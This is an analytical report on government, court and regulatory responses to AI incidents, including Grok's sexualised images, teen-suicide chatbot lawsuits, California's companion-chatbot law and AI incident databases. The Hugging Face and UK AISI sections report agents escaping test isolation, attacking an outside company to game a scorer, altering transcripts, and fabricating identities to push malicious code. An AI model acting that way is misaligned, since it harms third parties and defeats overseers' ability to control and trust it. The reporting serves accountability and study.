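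A second French approach probably didn't help. In March the prosecutors had told the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, that they suspected someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June. The statement quoted in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026) bases this suspicion on the timing and on the fact that X was "clearly losing momentum", which is thin support for an allegation of market manipulation.

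French and American prosecutors can work together well. The German Marshall Fund's *You Don't Do It, So I Will* describes how they cooperated in 2020 on a bribery case in which Airbus, the European aircraft maker, paid €3.6 billion in fines in France, Britain and the United States. But bribery is a crime in all three countries, and Airbus was not an American company. The refusal over X therefore shows less about judicial cooperation in general than about cases where the suspect is American and the offence partly concerns speech.

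The case continued despite the refusal, and less than three weeks later the prosecutors handed it to investigating judges. But the refusal did make it easier for Musk to stay away. Lawfare, an American legal and security site, compares him with Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, whom French police arrested in 2024 when his private jet landed in Paris. Durov is a French citizen, while Musk is an American whose government shares his outlook. Durov publicly took Musk's side over the letter.

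### Luxembourg: a fine that did not concern Grok

On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X and Musk at the EU's General Court, which hears challenges to the Commission's decisions. The Commission was investigating Grok when news of the application came out, but the court case is about the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on 5 December 2025, several weeks before the flood of sexualised images. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the three breaches: misleading blue verification badges, an opaque database of advertisements and poor access to data for researchers.

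Musk and two of his companies appealed in February. Some of their supporters present the case as a fight over speech. ADF International (2026), a conservative Christian legal group that is helping X, calls the DSA an "EU censorship law". The American government's public argument is more technical. Its objections, set out in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), concern jurisdiction and the "corporate veil", the principle that a company's debts and offences are generally not its shareholders'.

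The dispute is over who counts as the "provider" of X. The Commission held Musk and his companies jointly liable, citing the turnover of the "single economic unit" he ultimately controls. The department objects that this brought Musk into the case as a private individual, along with American companies that have no connection to X's service. The DSA caps fines at 6% of the provider's turnover, so the cap would be much higher if the provider included everything Musk controls than if it were X alone.

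The case could still affect Grok. Different companies built X and Grok, so the Commission will need to decide which of Musk's businesses is responsible for the images. A ruling against treating those businesses as a "single economic unit" would limit whom the Commission can fine over Grok and how much.

The court must first allow the United States to join the case. A state outside the EU has to show an interest in the result, and the department cites the effect a judgment could have on other American digital companies. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens and had plenty of evidence for the fine. According to Cook and Chan, he said of the tariff talks then under way, "From our perspective, nothing will change because of a DSA case."

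The American government had joined a technology company's lawsuit in Europe before 2026. In 2023 the Biden administration became a party to Meta's case against the Irish data protection authority, and neither Meta nor the authority objected. The Irish Times' *US Government joined to Meta’s case against Irish Data Protection Commission* (2023) reports that the administration wanted the court to have an accurate account of American law on government access to data. In 2026, by contrast, the government asked the court to annul a European decision, and an assistant attorney general promised not to "tolerate" such overreach.

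### The quarrel was older than the images

American officials had been objecting to European platform law for most of a year before Grok's flood of sexualised images began in late December 2025:

- **February 2025.** Vance told a security conference in Munich that European rules on online content suppressed political speech.
- **May 2025.** Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who demand that American platforms adopt global moderation policies, or who threaten to arrest people in the United States over their posts, as Time's *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media ‘Censorship’* reported.
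- **July 2025.** The House Judiciary Committee (2025) published a report attacking the DSA as censorship. It argued, for example, that the law's outside arbitrators for moderation disputes have an incentive to please the regulators who certify them.
- **December 2025.** Less than three weeks after the fine on X, the United States barred five Europeans, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton. Rubio accused "ideologues in Europe" of coercing American platforms to punish American viewpoints, according to Bloomberg's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025).

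European officials also had their replies ready. The European Commission (2025) answered the visa bans by asserting its "sovereign right to regulate economic activity". French President Emmanuel Macron called the bans "intimidation and coercion aimed at undermining European digital sovereignty", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Kendall's speech three weeks later and Regnier's remarks in September used much the same language.

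Each side has a better argument than the other tends to admit. The American worry about speech is reasonable when a regulator can fine a platform heavily over vague "systemic risks", because the platform may find it safest to delete lawful opinions. That worry has little bearing on a fake nude of a schoolgirl, and none on a misleading blue badge. Europe's claim to enforce its law on its own territory is strong when the victims or users are there. It is weaker when the penalty depends on the turnover of a rocket company in Texas, although EU competition law has long treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one business.

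Critics also doubt that Washington believes in its own principle. Techdirt's *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation* (2026) points out that the United States itself passed a law to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned app, and accuses the State Department of protecting Musk's business. The second charge has some support, because in July 2026 the Justice Department moved to intervene in an American lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, a case unrelated to speech or foreign regulators. But favour to Musk can't be the whole explanation, since the visa policy covers demands on any American platform.

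On the day Ofcom opened its case, Nick Anstead, a political communication scholar at the London School of Economics, predicted that "the trigger will get lost in the debate" (Nolan, 2026, *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*). He was mostly right. In April, members of Congress were promoting a resolution that urged tariffs, sanctions and visa revocations against Britain. The complaints reported in *Rulli measure seeks to condemn British over free expression* (The Vindicator, 2026) are about free speech in general and British officials' talk of extraditing Americans.

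So AI outputs only partly explain these diplomatic disputes. Without Grok's images, Britain would have had no reason to threaten a block that January, and Rogers would have had nothing to answer. But Washington had already given the same answer to other European measures. The French investigation of X's algorithm was almost a year old when the flood of images began, and X had called it politically motivated long before the Justice Department did. The EU fine would have reached the General Court even without Grok's images.

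### No protest over Indonesia and Malaysia

Offensive AI output alone does not seem to be enough to make the American government intervene. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked Grok, an American product, yet no public American protest against any of the blocks seems to have been reported. Britain had only talked about a block when it got into a row with Washington. Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* contrasts the three blocks with that row and mentions no American protest against them, though an embassy may have complained privately.

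| Government | Measure | Aimed at X itself? | Earlier public quarrel with Washington over platform law? | Public American response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Talk of a block, never ordered | Yes | Yes | Threats of retaliation |
| France | Criminal investigation | Yes | Yes | Refusal of legal assistance |
| EU | €120 million fine | Yes | Yes | Application to support X in court |
| Indonesia | Block on Grok, about three weeks | No | None comparable | None reported |
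| Malaysia | Block on Grok, 12 days | No | Some issues settled in a 2025 trade deal | None reported |
| Philippines | Block on Grok, about a week | No | None comparable | None reported |

One possible explanation is that the blocks were short and conditional. Trajano (2026) notes in *Grok* that all three governments presented them as ending once the company had better safeguards. Washington may have seen no point in protesting blocks that would soon end. But Rogers threatened Britain while the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks were in force and nobody knew how long they would last, so their length can't explain much on its own.

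Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States could have either encouraged or discouraged an American complaint. In the agreement, signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised to apply its laws to American social media companies transparently and without discrimination, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*. Rogers had complained that Britain singled out X while ignoring similar tools, and the United States could easily have made the same complaint against Malaysia under that promise. American officials may have preferred to protect a new deal that also covered rare earths and critical minerals, as USTR's *Fact Sheet* describes, or they may have decided that a regulator which had first sent notices and waited for answers was not discriminating.

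The other two explanations look stronger. First, the Asian governments blocked a chatbot but left the social network running, and a block on an image generator is much harder to describe as an attack on a "public square". Some coverage missed this distinction; Nolan, for example, wrote that Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked X. Second, none of the three governments was already in a public fight with Washington over platform law. Trajano adds that they had often blocked sites for pornography or gambling, so American officials may have seen the chatbot blocks as routine policing.

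These six cases can't separate the two explanations, because every government that drew an American response had already quarrelled with Washington and had also acted, or threatened to act, against X. Luna's example of Brazil doesn't help much either, because Brazil blocked X itself and the American measures against the country were also about the prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. A European order against Grok's own app that left X alone would be a better test. The EU's nudification ban makes such an order possible, since regulators can now order nudification products off the market.

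## What follows when an AI system is linked to a death or a break-in?

The disputes between Washington and European governments were about posts and pictures. The cases below involve more tangible harm, either deaths that relatives attribute to a chatbot or break-ins by AI agents. No government blocked a service over these cases, and most went to American courts under laws on defective products and deceptive business practices.

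### Two deaths and one ruling

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with invented characters, and he talked mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had developed chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company, and Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

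The order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out Garcia's allegations. She alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months and came to believe he was in love with one of the characters. Another character posed as a licensed therapist, and many characters claimed to be real people when users asked. His actual therapist didn't know about the app and attributed his problems to social media. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and up.

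The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes and that the app is not a "product" under product liability law. On 21 May 2025 she let most of the case go ahead. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide only whether the law would then offer a remedy. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that the app caused the boy's death, or even that the conversations affected him as his mother described.

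Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Judge Conway as holding that the app is a product where the claims concern its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". That distinction works for a missing age check, but less well for a character that insists it is human, because that statement is both an expression and the result of a design choice.

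The judge was also "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. But she accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive that output, so the company could still raise a free speech defence later in the case. The claims against Google also went ahead.

None of this has been tested at trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle this and several similar cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Her case produced an influential preliminary ruling but no finding on causation.

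The second case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, gave their son explicit instructions for suicide. The Florida complaint in the Setzer case is largely about a simulated relationship, while the Raines' most serious allegation is about information. The difference matters legally because information is closer to the "ideas or expressions" that Conway excluded from her product ruling.

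Many more families have sued since. A Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died has joined 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI will probably argue that the people who died were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT. That may be true of many of them, but a product that is dangerous mainly to vulnerable people can still be defective if its maker knew they were using it.

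### From the lawsuits to a law

Officials responded quickly to the Raine case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI that "the recent deaths are unacceptable", according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. They pointed out that OpenAI's founding documents list the safe use of AI among its goals. The two had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed both of them to accept its plan to restructure its business.

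On 11 September 2025, sixteen days after the Raines sued, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the risks to children. It used its power to study an industry, which lets it compel answers without accusing anyone of an offence. Five days later, Garcia testified at a US Senate hearing. In her written statement, she objected to features such as a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). As in her lawsuit, she was criticising how the company had built the app, which politicians can regulate more easily than what a character says.

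California state senator Steve Padilla introduced a chatbot bill in January 2025, after the Setzer case became public but months before Raine died, so Raine's death can have influenced only the bill's later stages. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) describes its rules as among the first on chatbots in the United States.

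The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as simple voice assistants and video game characters that talk only about the game. ChatGPT's office uses probably don't exempt it, because people also use it for company.

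Companies that offer companion chatbots in California have these main duties:

- **Disclosure.** They must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- **A suicide protocol.** They may not run the chatbot at all without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. It must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.
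- **Minors.** If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.
- **Reports.** From 1 July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and on how many crisis referrals they made.

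The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an earlier version of the bill, which required a protocol for "addressing" suicidal thoughts that a user expressed. The final text requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content. This is an improvement because it covers chatbots that raise the subject or encourage the user, as well as those that fail to react.

The law has gaps relevant to the cases that prompted it. The duties to minors apply only if the company knows the user's age, which gives it a reason not to ask. A teenager who chats for two hours every evening may never see the three-hour reminder. In the last exchange that Garcia's complaint quotes, her son expressed himself figuratively, and software that looks for explicit statements could easily miss such language. The number of referrals is also a poor measure of safety, because a high number may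 mean that a chatbot responds well to people in distress or that it attracts a lot of them.

No agency can fine a company under this law, but a person harmed by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, legal costs and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The published protocol may matter more to bereaved families than the minimum damages, because they can compare what the company promised with what its chatbot did.

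### The states sue OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state also alleges that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and asks the court to hold Altman personally liable. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge.

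Eight more American states, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, sued OpenAI on 14 October. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

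The states are relying mainly on consumer protection law, which forbids a company from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. Newsroom America traces the strategy to a case against Meta in New Mexico. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties because the company had told the public its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later added $567 million. This kind of case appeals to prosecutors because it depends on what the company knew and what it told the public. A jury can determine that from emails and advertisements, without deciding whether a chatbot's answer is speech or whether it caused a particular death.

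### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well they can attack software with known flaws. The agents were supposed to have no access to one another or to the open internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with the test. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

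The agents did little damage compared with what they might have done. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not touched its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said its own products and customer data were unaffected, though the agents had compromised parts of its research infrastructure.

The agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test they were taking. Both companies first said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave a slightly different explanation in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked.

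An oversight by the test's designers had left many of the agents with impossible tasks, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they found a general method of cheating within about four hours. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had reached each answer and disqualify cheats. Their attack on another company grew out of their efforts to get round this check, and some agents joined although they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched the check on.

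This makes the incident look less like theft and more like extreme test-gaming, but that is still worrying. An agent trying to get an answer key may stop once it has one, while an agent trying to deceive its examiner also has a reason to tamper with the evidence. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

METR's conclusion about motive is tentative. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, which was too much to read, so they left most of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It admits that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some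 of its editing, but it stands by its findings.

### California's suit

State officials reacted before anyone had explained the motive. On 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced a letter from 15 states demanding information. The states told OpenAI to preserve all records of the intrusion and warned that the company might have broken consumer protection and other laws, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, an odd choice of law for a computer intrusion.

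California went furthest. In January, Bonta ordered xAI to stop producing illegal sexual images. He opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

Bonta chose two civil claims that avoid the problem of intent, rather than treating the case as an ordinary hacking crime, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains. Hacking laws generally punish people who knowingly enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Turkish prosecutors had the same difficulty with Grok's insults, because an offence that depends on intent requires a person who had that intent.

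The first is deception, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta argues that OpenAI promised safety while it developed models that cheat, hide their misbehaviour from monitors and attack third parties. His best evidence is that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The company may reply that the two counts use different definitions. If they don't, it will have trouble explaining the gap, because both figures come from OpenAI.

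The second claim is public nuisance, which means interference with a right that a whole community shares, typically by polluting a river or blocking a road. California courts have also applied it to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. The claim looks less secure here because the July attack had one main victim, a private company. Bonta therefore has to rely on future danger to infrastructure, institutions and the public, whereas the lead paint was already on walls when those companies lost in court.

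The attack was also less obviously foreseeable than Bonta suggests. Developers knew that models sometimes cheat on tests, and OpenAI had set this one up to measure hacking ability, but that doesn't mean anyone expected hundreds of agents to organise a joint attack on an outside company. Still, a developer that gives thousands of agents a hacking test should at least be able to notice when they leave it, and it counts against OpenAI that Hugging Face detected the attack first.

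OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This objection has some merit, since on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because of a mistake in an outside company's test environment. But it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about the problem.

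Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. He also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted only 80 incidents as violations, the penalties would total $400,000 across both defendants, a trivial sum for a company of this size. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement to each customer. Either way, the order would matter more than the money, because it could put OpenAI's internal testing under a judge's supervision for years.

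### A test that a government ran

Less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institute ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges from 25 to 28 July 2026, and agents took such action in 19 instances. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

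In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute knows of no resulting harm, but called this the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world". It asked readers to interpret the incident with caution.

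One reason for caution is that the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, left it uncertain whether Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people.

The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses both facts. OpenAI, by contrast, had at least intended to keep its agents offline. If a private company had connected a hacking model to the internet without safeguards and let it deceive a stranger, a prosecutor like Bonta would surely have opened a complaint with those facts.

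No regulator seems to have publicly opened a case over it. There are innocent explanations. The attempts failed, so the maintainer had little to sue for, and the institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the test ended. But the institute is part of the government and can't credibly investigate its own decision to connect the model. Aviation has a better arrangement, in which a separate body investigates accidents whether the operator is an airline or the state.

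### Why the courts, and why it takes so long

Officials reacted to these harms almost as quickly as Indonesia reacted to Grok, which it blocked twelve days after the image-editing feature appeared. The trade commission issued its orders sixteen days after the Raine lawsuit, and the 15 states sent their letter thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement. Getting a result took longer, though. A Turkish court could hide fifty posts almost at once, while Garcia waited almost two years after her son's death for a settlement, and California's case against OpenAI has barely begun.

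Establishing whether the AI system caused the harm takes some of that time. Anyone who reads a chatbot's insult to a president can see that the chatbot produced it, but a death has many possible causes, and the evidence is in private chats and company files. Courts can force a company to hand over those files, but a ministry that simply blocks a website never sees them.

Some of the difference comes from the country rather than the type of harm. Nearly all the death and break-in cases come from the United States, where officials have little power to ban a chatbot's words and families can sue for large damages. In February 2023, by contrast, Italy's Garante restricted Replika, another companion chatbot, over risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It acted under data protection law and did not wait for a death.

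A block would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running inside OpenAI's own research systems, not in a public service. A state that wants to prevent such an incident has to regulate how a company develops and tests its models. The eight states that sued in October are asking courts for something like this. They want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. There is no accepted test for such alignment, so a judge in Iowa or Idaho who granted the request would have to devise one.

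## Why do some incidents escalate when most do not?

Escalation is less common than the blocks, lawsuits and protests of the past few years can make it seem. Its rate is unknown because nobody knows how many offensive or harmful outputs AI systems produce. Public databases of AI incidents are the best available clue.

### What the incident databases can tell us

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines 9,705 entries from three databases that collect AI incidents from news reports. The AI Incident Database supplied 1,200 entries, and 1,478 came from the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers controversies over algorithms and automation. The other 7,027 came from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers news from around the world almost in real time. For each entry, a language model (GPT-5-mini) read one article and listed any responses to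 the incident. It found a response in 6,902 entries, and the researchers obtained usable classifications for 6,893 of those.

Their classification sorts responses into eight groups. Four come from an MIT list of precautions an organisation can plan in advance, such as audits and staged launches. The researchers added four for what companies, courts and markets do after a failure: restrict the system, take legal or regulatory action, impose financial or commercial consequences, or deny responsibility. The model could give an entry up to five labels.

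Legal, regulatory or enforcement action was the most common of the four additions, appearing in 33.5% to 44.6% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Applying the lowest and highest shares to all 6,893 classified entries would give about 2,310 and 3,070 entries. The model found no response in another 2,803 entries, some of which did not describe an AI incident. Including those lowers the share to between 24% and 32%.

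The true share of AI incidents that reach a court or a regulator is probably lower than one in four, because a wrong answer that only one user sees, or that a company quietly fixes, never gets into a database. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers had discovered 456 of them, or 95%. The databases are also more likely to pick up incidents that led to lawsuits or fines, because those make news.

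The label also covers private lawsuits and penalties for users, not just government actions against developers, such as Italy's order against OpenAI. For example, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, and a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

The researchers used only the first article linked to each incident, which shifts the figure in the opposite direction. If a regulator opened a case a month later, the article would not mention it. An article may also describe problems at another company. When ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had killed two of his sons, the model labelled the entry as one in which a company had restricted a product. The article had mentioned that Apple suspended a news summary tool in Britain.

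Using a language model to classify entries is probably the smallest of these problems. Two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's choices, and the model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other. But the two people were labelling lists of actions that the model had already extracted from the articles. When a second language model compared a sample of those extracts with the articles, it judged about 13% of them unfaithful, mostly because the first model had left out a hedge or an attribution.

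Some of these errors bias the result upward and others downward, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The study still supports the weaker claim that more than half of the classified entries have no legal or regulatory label, even though the databases cover incidents that made the news and over-represent those involving legal trouble.

### Focusing events

Political scientists have long studied why one disaster changes the law while another of the same size changes nothing. John Kingdon gave an influential answer in 1984. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his answer to an earlier "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably.

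Kingdon described three parallel streams: problems competing for attention, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, including the public mood and which party is in power. When advocates manage to join the three, they have a window of opportunity. Often a problem needs a push first. One kind of push is what Kingdon called a focusing event, which can be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol, or a policymaker's personal experience.

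Birkland (2018) finds that description too broad. He defines a "potential" focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible, mainly to one area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether it will have any effect. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes and applies this definition.

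A chatbot's public outburst meets the timing condition unusually well, because ministers see the screenshot at the same time as everyone else. Many AI failures are too common to meet the rarity condition. Chatbots invent facts about people so often that another false biography resembles a slowly worsening statistic, which Kingdon classed separately as an "indicator". A large loss is not enough either. In a 2023 promotional video, Google's chatbot Bard made a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. The loss fell on shareholders, and no government had to respond.

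Birkland argues that an event gives the advocates of a particular change more effective arguments, which is useful only if they already have a change in mind. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention in the United States, but DeLeo and colleagues note that these shootings seldom lead to changes in the law, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem and its solution.

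The new AI laws look more like the oil spill case. The European Parliament already had a suitable bill before it when Grok's images spread, as did California's legislature when the Raines sued, so lawmakers could respond to public anger by adding a few paragraphs to an existing bill.

Focusing-event theory explains blocks and investigations less well. Advocates need a window of opportunity because legislatures are slow and have crowded agendas, but Indonesia's ministry could block Grok on its own authority. Blocks and investigations depend on who already has the power to act and whether they want to use it.

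### Tay, 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon found that it would repeat whatever they told it to and that it picked up their phrases. Within hours it was posting tweets that praised Hitler, abused feminists and denied the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and apologised two days later. No government seems to have taken formal action.

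Tay and Grok both publicly denied the Holocaust on the same social network, Grok in posts about Auschwitz in November 2025. French prosecutors took up Grok's posts within two days but apparently never acted on Tay's, although Holocaust denial was already a crime in France when Tay appeared.

Several differences could explain this. Tay wrote in English, while Grok's post was in French. Many of Tay's worst posts only repeated a user's words, and Tay was offline within a day, while Grok's post stayed up for two days. Tay was a novelty, but X users tag Grok to ask "is this accurate?", as PolitiFact describes, so a false answer from Grok looks more authoritative. The prosecutors were also already investigating X in 2025. With only one case of each kind, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

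### Grok and "white genocide", May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. In one case described in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a user wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary, and Grok answered by discussing murders of white farmers and an anti-apartheid song, and called the genocide claim "highly debated". A South African court had found the claim untrue in February, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025).

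The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) takes its title from Grok's own explanation, though a chatbot's account of its instructions is poor evidence. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt.

The episode came in the middle of a diplomatic crisis. In February, President Trump had signed an order accusing South Africa of persecuting its white minority and had halted all foreign aid to the country. The United States had also expelled the South African ambassador. Three days before Grok's replies, 49 Afrikaners left South Africa under Trump's offer to take them in as refugees. A week after the replies, Trump confronted President Cyril Ramaphosa with the genocide claim in the Oval Office (Imray and Madhani, 2025). Musk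 was born in Pretoria and had spread the same claim on X.

#### Did Pretoria protest?

There is no sign that the South African government protested to xAI or Washington about Grok. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the presidency, rejected the talk of genocide on 15 May. But in her remarks, reported in The Citizen's *Musk's Grok 'instructed' to spread unsolicited white genocide stories in South Africa*, she was responding to the American refugee offer and explaining why the farmers did not qualify as refugees.

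South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation later listed its earlier statements in the dispute. They cover the refugee programme, farm crime, an American account of human rights in South Africa and Trump's executive order, but not Grok. This is weak evidence that the department did not complain about Grok, because the list is about the American government's conduct and a complaint about a company's chatbot might not belong on it. An official may also have complained privately. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an account of the incident and of xAI's response, mentions no action by any government.

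The silence came despite publicity. The AI Incident Database's *Black South Africans* page appears to link 22 reports to the incident. OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025) classes it as an AI incident because such replies can mislead users and spread harmful narratives, although they fit the organisation's formal definition poorly. In South Africa, the Mail & Guardian's *Grok's 'white genocide' misinformation shows need for African-tailored AI algorithms* (2025) treated the replies as disinformation about the country and a sign of its digital vulnerability.

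Ramaphosa probably had more to lose than to gain from a protest. His office said he wanted to "reset the strategic relationship" with Washington, according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok linked unrelated queries to 'white genocide'*, and he was about to meet the American president, who counted Musk as an ally. The president was also making the "white genocide" claim himself, so getting xAI to correct Grok would have done little to counter it.

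#### Did the incidents add up?

The May incident may still have contributed to later escalation. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that single events tend not to create an opportunity for change, and that opportunities arise as experience of a problem accumulates. Grok's history seems to fit this pattern. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation, and governments seem not to have acted on that either. The Turkish court order and Poland's complaint followed in July, the French criminal inquiry in November, and three national blocks in January 2026.

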